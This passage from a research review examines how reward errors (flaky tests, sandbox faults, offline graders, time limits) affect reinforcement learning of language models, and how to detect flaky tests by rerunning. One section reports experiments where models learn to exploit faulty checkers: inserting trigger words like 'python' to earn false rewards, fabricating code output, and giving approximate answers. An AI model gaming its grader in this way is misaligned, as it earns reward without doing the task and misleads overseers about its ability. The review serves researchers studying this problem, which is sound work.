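Rad and colleagues agree that a KL penalty has this effect, and they left the penalty out of their experiments. Gupta and Joshi point out that this resolves the contradiction between the two theories. However, the penalty probably doesn't explain the large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues measured, because they set β to only 0.01. With that value, their formula puts the final share for the same task above 99.9% even at J = 0.1, although Rad and colleagues' equation treats the penalty differently and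 allows a larger effect. Limited training time and unstable updates from groups of only five rollouts seem more likely causes.

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without clipping, GRPO's usual limit on each update. In a separate 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary clipping raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0% at J = 0.7 and from 41.8% to 48.5% at J = 0.3. Very tight clipping lowered accuracy slightly at J = 0.7 and by about seven points at J = 0.3. The test had no run without reward errors, so it doesn't show whether ordinary clipping protects against those errors or improves training in general.

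The effect of random rewards depends on the starting model, and some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to clipping, or to skills that the model already had and training only brought out.

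Other work also finds that the starting model matters. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they already do well, but gain nothing from them on tasks they do poorly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the reference answers were wrong, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

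A Qwen model's good score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that reward errors are harmless. This concern applies less to Rad and colleagues' experiment, because uninformative rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on Python problems by only 0.6 points. Llama models are also not always sensitive to reward errors. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest loss in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, and in a single run by Plesner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.5 points from its best score when they inverted 20% of the groups.

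Some of the disagreement is about errors that repeat rather than random ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reference answers that were taken from the model's own mistakes and were wrong every time a problem came up. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training on bad data look safer than it was.

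Zhu and Kang object that the random flips in Lv and colleagues' experiments are unrealistic, because a mathematics checker normally returns the same result for the same answer every time. That is a fair criticism for mathematics, but a flaky test can pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Random flips are a better model of flaky tests than of the checkers in most of these experiments. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers are more like the stable but wrong tests described at the start.

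The evidence suggests that random errors don't change the average direction of learning as long as J is above zero, but they usually reduce accuracy somewhat when the number of training steps is limited. In code training where errors affected individual rollouts, the measured losses were about two to five points at J of 0.7 to 0.8.

### How this applies to flaky tests

All these experiments used far more errors than flaky tests would normally cause, and most spread them evenly over the training tasks, whereas real flakiness affects only a minority of tasks. Suppose 11% of tasks contain flaky tests, as *Large Language Monkeys* found in SWE-bench Lite, and those tests reject 9.6% of correct patches for each affected task, as in the earlier example of five flaky tests. If the model solves all tasks about equally often, the overall false negative rate is only about 1.1%, and J is about 0.99.

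No experiment here tested such a low rate, and most would have been too imprecise to measure its effect. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 5% of groups, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7. A comparison that imprecise could not reliably detect a real loss of half a point.

An average J can also hide a few very bad tasks. GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so each task has its own J. An average of 0.99 over 100 tasks could mean that every task has J = 0.99 and gives a slightly weaker signal, or that 99 tasks have perfect tests and one has J = 0 and gives pure noise. One useless task among many good ones may do little harm, particularly if the model learns the relevant skills from other tasks. But if the flaky tasks are mostly of one kind, such as network programming, the model may learn little about that kind of work. None of these experiments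 compared noise spread evenly across tasks with noise concentrated in a few.

The errors may not be fully random. A test with a tight time limit rejects slow correct solutions more often than fast ones, so the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. In that case, J alone isn't enough to predict the result of training.

The experiments above also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which answered short problems in a single response. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of reward errors published up to September 2026 and found none that trained a model on agentic tasks, such as repairing a software project over many turns. Rollouts on agentic tasks take much longer, so the same amount of computation produces fewer rewards over which random errors can cancel out.

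## Which environment failures push training in a wrong direction?

The most harmful failures are those that depend on what the model wrote. If a test suite rejects one correct patch in ten at random, every kind of correct patch has the same chance of passing, so the model gains nothing by switching between them. Suppose instead that one correct patch in ten uses a certain library, and the suite rejects all of those patches. The false negative rate is still 10%, but the model can now get more reward by avoiding the library.

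A wrong reward is a systematic error if it depends on some property of the solution other than its correctness. A model can learn to avoid systematic false negatives and to trigger systematic false positives. The error rates then change during training, so Youden's J at the start may not predict the result well.

### An experiment with artificial errors

The clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment on arithmetic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers knew the correct rewards and could add errors of their choice. This is how often the trained models answered new sums correctly:

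| Error added to the rewards | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject correct answers that contain a certain formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept incorrect answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
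| Accept any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did almost no lasting harm here, because the models learned to leave out the formatting code. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed learning. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. But if a grader rejects every solution to a certain kind of task, the model can't avoid the false negatives this way and gets no useful signal from those tasks.

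Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right value, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so most groups no longer gave any training signal. The model had learned to give close answers, and training did little to make them exact.

The two trigger words affected the models differently. With "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to the start of an ordinary answer. With "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, so their answers were wrong.

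Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. For a phrase t, it is

C(t) = the average correct advantage of the answers that contain t

where the correct advantage is the one that an answer would get if the rewards had no errors. C(t) is positive if answers with the phrase are better than average, and negative if they are worse. The researchers then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Here are four of the phrases they used with OLMo3-7B:

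| Phrase | Share of answers that contained it before training | C(t) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but training had opposite effects on them. The model used "reason step by" often enough for the false rewards to reinforce it, and ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. It used "let me verify" less often, and that phrase became rarer as the model learned to solve the sums.

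The initial error rate alone would not have predicted these results. In another test, the researchers accepted incorrect answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of incorrect answers that earned a reward but lowered final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

Flaky tests rarely give a wrong result every time, so a further experiment with intermittent false rewards is more relevant to them. When the trigger "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training went almost as well as without errors. Youden's J helps explain the difference, because among answers that contain the trigger it is 0 if the trigger always works, 0.2 if it works 80% of the time and 0.5 if it works half the time. A patch with a race condition that passes four runs out of five resembles the 80% case,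 so it could still do considerable harm if the model wrote such patches often.

The experiment used artificial triggers and an arithmetic task, so it shows that systematic errors can cause such damage, but not how often real test suites do. The general pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Naturally occurring errors can be milder. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on short Python problems where weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. In a mathematics experiment, a checker's natural false negatives lowered the final score from 54.5 to 51.8.

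### How a busy machine penalises slow solutions

A time limit can cause systematic errors even if nobody intended to reward speed. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a chess program took 45.2% longer for each step when background tasks used half the machine's capacity.

Suppose a programming problem has a time limit of two seconds, and a model writes eight solutions:

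- Four are correct and take 0.4 seconds.
- Two are correct and take 1.5 seconds.
- Two are incorrect.

On an idle machine, all six correct solutions finish within the two-second limit. If the machine becomes 45.2% slower, the fast solutions take 0.58 seconds and still pass, but the slow ones take 2.18 seconds and fail. At that speed, a correct solution passes only if it would take less than about 1.38 seconds on an idle machine.

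Now suppose the machine is busy for half of the gradings, and that all eight solutions run under the same load. The tests reject two of the six correct solutions half the time, so the false negative rate is one in six, or about 17%. The table compares the average GRPO advantages with those from random rejections at the same rate:

| Solutions | No errors | Random rejections | Time limit on a busy machine |
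|---|---|---|---|
| Four fast and correct | +0.58 | +0.45 | +0.79 |
| Two slow and correct | +0.58 | +0.45 | −0.21 |
| Two incorrect | −1.73 | −1.35 | −1.37 |

J is about 0.83 in both columns with errors. Random rejections weaken the signal, but training still reinforces every correct solution. With the time limit, training reinforces fast solutions more than it would with error-free rewards and discourages slow ones, even though they are correct. In this example, the average advantage of the slow solutions turns negative once the machine is busy for more than about 37% of gradings.

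A preference for fast programs can steer a model away from a simple, reliable, but slower method, though it may also be harmless or even welcome. Huang and colleagues measured the slowdown but did not study whether it changed what a model learned.

Memory limits can favour some methods over others in a similar way, as in the Anthropic experiment described earlier.

### Faults in real training systems

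The developers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5 found that their sandboxes were a major source of wrong rewards. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, an audit of early rollouts found at least one sandbox fault in about 16% of them. The report gives figures for two of the causes:

| Fault | Share affected before repair | Repair | Share affected after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly full disks caused timeouts | 6–7% of rollouts | Delete unneeded images sooner | Below 1% |
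| Graders read the wrong environment variables | 6–7% of samples | Correct the sandbox's start-up settings | Below 1% |

When the training software started a remote sandbox, it set some environment variables (named settings that programs can read) that could override the system's own. Some graders then read the wrong values and gave wrong verdicts, which effectively reversed the rewards. Another fault gave the model empty output, and in the worst cases this lasted about 40 steps in a row and spoiled the reward for the whole attempt.

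After the repairs, the overall error rate fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times less frequent. This is the strongest production evidence that environment faults can destabilise training. But it is a before-and-after comparison by one team, which had also been tuning its algorithm and changing its training data, so the repairs may not account for all of the improvement.

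The collapses are also hard to explain by random errors alone. If the settings fault had reversed 6.5% of rewards at random, J would have been 0.87, and the theory in the previous section predicts slower learning at that value, not collapse. The errors may have been concentrated in tasks whose graders used the affected variables. J could then have been far below zero for those tasks and close to 1 for the others. The empty outputs and timeouts may also have contributed, but the team did not test the faults separately.

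Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, argue that environment faults are often systematic. While training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents, they used 147 environments and made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Some faults prevent proper grading, but the environment still returns a score of 0, as if the work had failed. They say these false zeros correlate with the model's behaviour and therefore bias what it learns.

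Their list of repairs makes this plausible:

- Faults that could end a session, such as running out of memory or transferring very large files, affected 49 repositories.
- Incorrect grading or broken tasks affected 34.
- Conflicts between agents that used the same files, counters or graders at the same time affected 24.

Attempts that use memory-heavy methods are more likely to run out of memory, and agents that do more work in parallel are more likely to conflict. If these faults produce false zeros, they penalise memory-heavy methods and parallel work. However, the counts are of repositories that needed a repair, so they don't measure how often each fault occurred. Zarov and colleagues also did not measure how the false zeros changed the model.

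*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, gives some support to the idea that an agent's behaviour affects which faults it meets. It ran the same model and sandbox system with three different agent programs, which manage the model's tools and conversation. It excluded 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code because of timeouts or set-up failures. Timeouts were the main cause with Claude Code, and set-up failures with OpenCode. However, this comparison is between agent programs, not between solutions to the same task.

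Du and colleagues also list three environment faults that can keep the reward from reflecting the quality of the model's work. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader itself applied the reference patch. The other two faults, for which they give no rates, were graders that needed network access and repositories that were not fully built.

A grader that applies the reference patch will often accept every attempt, which gives GRPO no learning signal. It could do more harm if a model's correct patch changes the same lines as the reference patch, because the reference patch may then fail to apply. A grader that treats this as a failed solution would reject the correct patch and accept an empty one, making J negative for that task.

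The network and build faults can instead give every attempt in a group a reward of 0, which also gives GRPO no learning signal. They cause wrong updates when they affect only some of the attempts. For example, a package server outage affects only attempts that try to download something during the outage. Huang and colleagues warn that such outages can make agents fail and corrupt their rewards, but they do not report how often outages occurred or what models learned from them. One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about three million sandboxes a day, so a fault in just 0.1% of them would affect 3,000.

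Environment faults can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, a fault in task setup caused the validation score to fall from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader. If the other 112 counted as failures and the model's ability had not changed, the expected score would be about 0.19, so the missing attempts would explain most of the fall.

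Auriel W, who has worked on Google's Gemini models, describes a less obvious case in the essay *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. A simulated sales system returns out-of-date customer records when it is busy. An agent makes a sensible decision based on those records, receives a low reward and learns to avoid the correct procedure. The example is illustrative and includes no measurements. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W suggests repairing the environment first if its failure rate is above 5%. The failure rate of KAT-Coder's early system was three times that.

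### How an offline grader can reject correct patches

Blocking the network during grading can prevent a correct patch from getting the packages it needs. Ding and colleagues tested how often this happens in SWE-bench Pro, using patches from published agent runs that had already passed the benchmark's official tests.

They ran each patch three times under each of three conditions:

- a simulation of normal network access, with the required packages available from a local copy
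- the benchmark's offline option, with only the packages already in the image
- the offline option plus the packages that the patch itself had requested

If a patch passed with the simulated network, failed offline and passed again when the researchers restored its packages, the missing packages probably caused the offline failure. The researchers included only tasks for which the offline grader still accepted the reference patch and rejected an empty one, which left 281 patches for 110 tasks.

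None of the 281 patches lost its accepted verdict, but only the 59 written in Go could have shown an effect. The three conditions were identical for the other 222, which were written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

If the 59 patches were independent, zero rejections would put the 95% upper limit on the true rejection rate at 4.95%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no rejections would be (1 − 0.0495)⁵⁹, or 5%. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and patches for the same task may need the same packages. Treating each task as one observation gives an upper limit of 11.3% for the share of tasks with a rejection. The researchers also had to exclude 13 other Go patches, some of which may have failed because of missing packages.

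They then examined a different approach, in which the grader has a stored collection, or cache, of the packages that the reference patch needs. LEGO-RL's software can build such caches for Go tasks, and Ding and colleagues reconstructed its method. The cache can fail as follows:

1. The reference patch uses certain packages, and the cache stores exactly those versions.
2. A model writes a correct patch that uses another package, or another version of the same one.
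3. The offline grader cannot find that version, so the program does not build.
4. The required tests cannot pass, and the patch gets a reward of 0.

The usual checks do not reveal this problem. The reference patch passes because the cache contains everything it needs, and an empty patch still fails. Repeating the grading does not reveal it either, because the same package is missing every time.

To test whether the problem could occur, the researchers chose 11 Go tasks whose reference patches changed the project's packages. Eight of the reference patches failed with the ordinary offline option, but all 11 passed with the cache. However, among 15 accepted patches written by AI models, the cache caused six to fail all three runs. All six passed every run once the researchers added the missing packages.

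One of the affected tasks came from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Patches from three models each added a version of semver (a library for comparing version numbers) that the reference solution did not use. These patches had passed the official tests but failed in the grader with the cache.

The researchers chose tasks in which the reference patch changed packages, because the problem was most likely to appear there, so the six rejections out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often it happens. All six came from three tasks. In their larger samples, five tasks had reference patches of this kind, and the cache caused no rejections in any of them. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the problem is much less common than 40%.

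A missing package could still matter for the tasks it affects. Suppose a model writes eight correct patches for a task, and three fail because they use a package that is missing from the cache. GRPO gives each of those three an advantage of −1.29 and each of the other five +0.77, and it favours patches that avoid the package whenever the task comes up again. Ding and colleagues graded existing patches without training a model, so their study does not show whether a model would learn to avoid unfamiliar packages.

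## How many repeated runs does it take to find a flaky test?

The usual way to find a flaky test is to run it repeatedly on the same code and see whether the result changes. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how often the test fails. A test that fails one time in ten needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of failing at least once, and a test that fails one time in a hundred needs about 300. Several pipelines that build coding tasks run each test only three times.

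### The arithmetic of rerunning

Suppose a test fails with probability f in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes all n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance that it fails all of them is fⁿ. In every other case the results are mixed and the test is flaky. The chance of detecting it is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − fⁿ

| Failure rate | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
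|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 6 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

A flaky test that fails 90% of the time is as hard to detect as one that fails 10% of the time, because swapping f and 1 − f doesn't change the formula. Gruber and colleagues use a version that also accounts for runs in which the test framework skips the test, since those runs don't show whether it passes or fails.

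The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a test that has never failed. If it has passed n runs in a row, set (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With a failure rate above this, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. It is about 1% after 300 clean runs, 6% after 50 and 26% after ten. After three it is 63%, so three clean runs can't even rule out a test that fails more often than it passes. (Ding and colleagues applied this formula to their 59 Go patches, and would have needed 99 to rule out a rejection rate of 3%.)

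The flaky tests that are hardest to detect also each do the least harm. If a test fails a correct patch with probability f on each run, the chance that it passes n validation runs and then wrongly rejects a correct patch on the next run is f(1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is highest when f = 1/(n + 1), where it is 10.5% with three validation runs, 3.5% with ten and 0.7% with 50. These figures are for a single test, and a task may have many.

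A task is also easier to identify as flaky when it has many flaky tests. In the earlier example of five independent tests that each fail 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in three runs is 26%, compared with 6% for a single such test.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a test needs a web service that is down one day in ten. Ten runs on ten separate days have a 65% chance of detecting the problem, but ten runs in one afternoon will nearly always give the same result. The infrastructure failures that Gruber and colleagues found often followed this pattern. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, warn that shared caches, competing jobs and changes in processor speed can also link runs. Failures then tend to cluster, with longer clean stretches between them than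 the formula predicts, so the calculated number of runs may be too low. Spreading the runs over several machines and days helps more than adding runs on the same machine and day.

### Three rules for the same runs

A team also has to decide what to do with mixed results. This table shows how often a test would get through validation with the reference patch under three common rules:

| Failure rate | All three runs must pass | Two of three runs must pass | One pass in up to ten attempts |
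|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 73% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring every run to agree removes more flaky tests than any looser rule. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which describes a method for training software agents, admits a task only if its tests give identical results in three runs. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a project through a series of changes, applies the rule to individual tests. It excludes any test whose results differ across three runs and can keep the rest of the task. This preserves more tasks but leaves fewer tests to check each patch.

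A majority vote works better for estimating a patch's usual verdict than for finding flaky tests. Ding and colleagues used it to compare verdicts between machines and images, where one odd result shouldn't decide the comparison. It is a weak filter for training tasks, because a test that fails 10% of the time gets through 97% of the time.

Software companies commonly accept a test if it passes once in several runs. Berndt, Nochta and Bach (2023), in *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA*, explain that SAP reruns a failed test three times and accepts it if any rerun passes. If the runs are independent, a test that fails 10% of the time will block a developer only once in 10,000 changes. However, the reruns take a lot of computing time. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, cite a figure of 500 hours a day for one stage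 of SAP HANA's testing.

When a team uses this rule to choose training tasks, it can let flaky tests through. *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools and computing for training AI models, validated public task collections. The company ran the tests on each reference patch and retried failures up to ten times to separate flaky tasks from broken ones. A test that fails half the time has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the task then goes into training with one grading run per patch, that test rejects half the correct patches.

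Retrying until a test passes therefore removes broken tasks but keeps nearly all the flaky ones. Prime Intellect also ran independent second passes to find the noisy tasks. How much a second pass helps depends on whether it also retries failed tests. A single run would detect the flaky test in this example half the time, whereas retrying up to ten more times until it passes would almost never detect it.

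### What thousands of runs found

For *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, which took more than five years of computing time. They found that 811 of the 22,245 tests, or 3.6%, were flaky. This share may be higher than in ordinary projects, because all 24 had appeared in earlier research on flaky tests. Parry and colleagues found their clusters of failures in these records, but count 810 flaky tests because one had no error messages to study.

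The researchers then estimated how many of these tests a smaller number of runs would have found. The table gives the total and four of the projects:

| Project | Flaky tests | Found by 10 runs | Found by 100 runs | Found by 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Boot | 163 | 71% | 71% | 77% |
| Alluxio | 116 | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| OkHttp | 100 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Hector | 33 | 3% | 3% | 100% |
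| All 24 projects | 811 | 26% | 45% | 67% |

Ten runs would have found about a quarter of the flaky tests, and 1,000 runs about two thirds. About a third of the tests failed ten times or fewer in 10,000 runs. The sudden jumps for Alluxio and Hector mean that many tests in the same project failed at similar rates, as one would expect if they shared a cause. No single number of runs suits every project. In Spring Boot, 100 runs find hardly more flaky tests than ten runs do, while in Hector, 100 runs miss nearly all the flaky tests that 1,000 runs find.

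Even 10,000 runs missed some tests that other researchers had already found to be flaky in the same versions of the projects. Alshammari and colleagues found only 10 of the 20 flaky tests from one earlier study and 28 of the 70 from another. They checked the old logs for the second study and confirmed that the tests they had missed were flaky.

Gruber and colleagues' results for Python are similar, although they used far fewer runs. For flaky tests that don't depend on order:

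- Ten runs would find at most about 33%.
- Finding 80% would take about 110 runs on average.
- The median test would need 170 runs for a 95% chance of detection, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%.

The last of these figures is the most useful guide to how many runs a team needs, but it is probably too low because it comes only from tests that had already failed at least once in the experiment. New flaky tests were still appearing at nearly the same rate after 150 runs. The researchers estimate that they had found at least 61% of the flaky tests of this kind.

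Checking whether a test is flaky takes far fewer reruns after a failure than after a pass. Most flaky tests usually pass, so for the majority of them, one rerun after a failure was enough to give a 95% chance of seeing a pass. Order-dependent tests needed three reruns.

Kim and colleagues studied Qiskit, a software library for programming quantum computers, whose tests run on ordinary processors. They ran the tests of 23 releases 10,000 times each and found 62 flaky tests among 27,026. The median failure rate was 0.09%, and a test that fails at that rate would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of detection. Three tests failed at least 99% of the time. Most of the 62 were flaky in several releases.

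The number of flaky tests also changed abruptly between releases, from 21 in version 0.45.1 to none in 0.45.2 and 18 in 0.45.3. Changes to the code might explain this, but so might conditions on the computing cluster when each batch ran. In an earlier round of the experiment, Qiskit's developers pointed out that the researchers were running more tests in parallel than the project normally does, and the researchers saw less flakiness when they ran fewer at once.

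### Changing the conditions between runs

Rerunning tests under the same conditions can only reveal faults that those conditions trigger. Kim and colleagues kept the test order fixed and added no load, so they treat their counts as lower bounds. Some tools deliberately vary the conditions instead.

The tool iDFlakies runs Java tests in different orders to find tests that pass in one order and fail in another. According to Kim and colleagues, its developers used it to find 422 flaky tests in 82 projects. Once it finds an order that makes a test fail, it can repeat that order to confirm the result.

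Shuffling can detect a flaky test in a few runs. If a test fails whenever one polluter runs before it, it will fail in half of all random orders, and six shuffled runs have a 97% chance of detecting it by producing both a pass and a failure. Running the suite in one order and then in reverse is also enough, unless another test undoes the polluter's effect in between. A test with ten polluters is harder to detect by shuffling because it passes only when it runs before all ten, which happens in one of every 11 random orders on average. Gruber and colleagues found that the median order-dependent test needed 31 shuffled runs for a 95% chance of detection.

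iDFlakies can also repeat one test several times in the same process. As Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, this exposes tests that pass the first time and fail the next because they leave something behind. The SAP HANA tests that increased a counter and never reset it are an example. Reruns that start from a fresh container each time would miss them.

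**Seeds and unordered data.** NonDex detects tests that rely on an order the programming language doesn't guarantee. When a program asks for the items in an unordered collection, NonDex returns them in a different but valid order. For Python sets of strings, starting each run in a new process with a different hash seed has a similar effect. Using the same seed for every validation run would hide the tests' dependence on order.

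Rafi and colleagues describe a test from Apache Commons Collections that writes the current time, to the nearest second, to two outputs and checks that they match. It fails only if the clock moves to the next second between the two writes. If the writes were a millisecond apart, that would happen about once in 1,000 runs. When the researchers inserted a two-second delay between the writes, the test failed every time. Adding a delay is a good way to confirm a suspected cause, but someone first has to work out where to put it. Setting the sandbox's clock to just before midnight, or to a date a year ahead, doesn't require that knowledge and can expose other mistakes in how code handles time.

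The tool Shaker runs tests while other programs compete for the processor and memory, so that tests with short waits or race conditions fail more often. In its original evaluation on 75 flaky tests from Android apps, Shaker detected 95% of them, while the same number of plain reruns detected 37.5%.

In a September 2026 trial on Python, *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira found no such advantage. They took tests that Gruber and colleagues had found to be flaky regardless of the order they ran in, and managed to run 137 of them 100 times with each method. Shaker detected 51 (37.2%) and plain reruns detected 49 (35.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

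Individual tests show when the extra load helps:

| What the test checks | Failures in 100 plain runs | Failures in 100 runs with Shaker |
|---|---|---|
| A one-second timer is accurate to within 10 milliseconds | 0 | 6 |
| A background program has recorded two web requests | 0 | 51 |
| A randomised search finds the best solution | 5 | 11 |

The first two tests depend on timing. The third depends on random numbers, which a busy processor doesn't affect, and Leal and colleagues attribute its different counts to chance. Among the tests in their sample whose flakiness had a known cause, most involved randomness or the network, so Shaker had few timing faults to expose. Leal and colleagues also used the load settings from the original Java and Android work, and settings chosen for Python might work better.

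Only 62 of the 137 known flaky tests (45.3%) gave mixed results with either method, and another 61 passed every time. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since Gruber and colleagues' figures imply that about 110 plain runs should find 80% of such tests. Leal and colleagues used different machines and a newer version of Python, and they ran each test alone instead of with the rest of its suite. Any of these differences could have removed the condition that made a test fail. A list of flaky tests from one organisation's machines may therefore be a poor guide to which tests will be flaky on another's, so a team should repeat the check on the system it will use for training.

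Repeated runs should vary the same conditions that will vary in training. If a grader always runs the same tests in the same order in a new sandbox, shuffling them during validation will lead a team to reject tasks that would have worked. If the training sandboxes will be busy, a team that validates on idle machines will accept tests that later fail.

### Predicting flakiness without rerunning

Because repeated reruns are slow, researchers have tried to use a test's code or a single run to predict whether it is flaky. FlakeFlagger, a program by Alshammari and colleagues, uses features such as a test's running time, how much code it executes and how recently that code changed. It flagged 1,005 of 21,734 tests, including 599 of the 808 known flaky ones. Its precision (the share of flagged tests that are flaky) was therefore 60%, and its recall (the share of flaky tests that it flags) was 74%.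 An earlier method based on the words in the test code had similar recall but only 11% precision.

Based on these results, a team could rerun fewer than 5% of its tests and still find most of the flaky ones. But the researchers mixed tests from all the projects before dividing them into training and evaluation sets, so the program had usually been trained on other tests from the same project. In the six projects with three or fewer flaky tests, it found none of them.

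Gültekin and colleagues examined how much this matters for newer predictors that use a language model to read the test code. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. One predictor, Flakify, had a published F1 score of 0.79 on the FlakeFlagger data. The score fell to 0.64 after they corrected an error that had let the model keep what it learned from the evaluation tests. On projects it had not seen in training, Flakify scored 0.07, lower than the 0.14 it would have scored by calling every test flaky.

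On another benchmark, the same kind of model found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unseen projects. It probably did better there because that benchmark keeps only types of flakiness that tend to be visible in the code, such as fixed waits and unordered collections. Someone reading the code can't tell that a server sometimes responds slowly.

Berndt, Nochta and Bach reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.99 when predicting which SAP HANA tests were flaky, but they doubt that the predictions are useful. The word most strongly linked to flakiness was "virtual", which refers to tables stored on remote systems, and developers can't stop testing those. This objection is weaker for training, where a team could rerun the suspicious tests more often. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar projects is a greater obstacle, because training tasks can come from thousands of repositories.

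### Why a stable reference patch is not enough

Running the tests more times on the reference patch can't show how they behave with other patches. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent, points out that validation usually runs a test suite on only two patches, the empty one and the reference. A model's patch may execute different code, so a test that is stable with the reference patch can be flaky with the model's.

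With a two-second time limit, for example, a reference patch that takes 0.5 seconds could pass 1,000 runs in a row, while a correct patch that takes 1.9 seconds fails whenever the machine is slightly slow. Fixed random seeds can cause a similar problem. The reference patch draws the same random numbers on every run, and the test always passes. If a model's patch draws one extra number early on, every later number changes, and a test with a narrow acceptable range may fail.

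Ding and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Pro gives some idea of how often other patches behave differently. They took 292 patches that had passed the official tests, all for tasks whose reference patch passed every run, and graded each one three times with simulated network access. Of these, 11 (3.8%) failed at least once. Some of the failures may have come from the simulation, which could have lacked files that a patch needed, so 3.8% is not an estimate of flakiness.

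Rerunning a sample of the model's own patches would cover more of these cases, but the results are harder to interpret. When the reference patch passes some runs and fails others, the cause is usually the test or the environment, but a model's patch may do the same because it introduced an intermittent bug. The sample would also become outdated as training changes the kinds of patches the model writes.

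## What share of training tasks is discarded for flakiness?

Teams that removed tasks only because repeated runs gave different results lost between 2.9% and 9.4% of them. Some published losses are far larger, up to 80%, but those also include tasks with broken images, tasks that an empty patch could solve, and tests that fail every time on another organisation's machines.

### What the dataset builders checked

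The builders of most large open collections describe running the tests before and after the fix, but not repeating either run.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) spent about 200 hours setting up environments for SWE-Gym, as described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They kept a task if more tests passed with the reference patch than with the original code, which left 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. This rule compares totals, so a single flaky test can qualify a task by chance.

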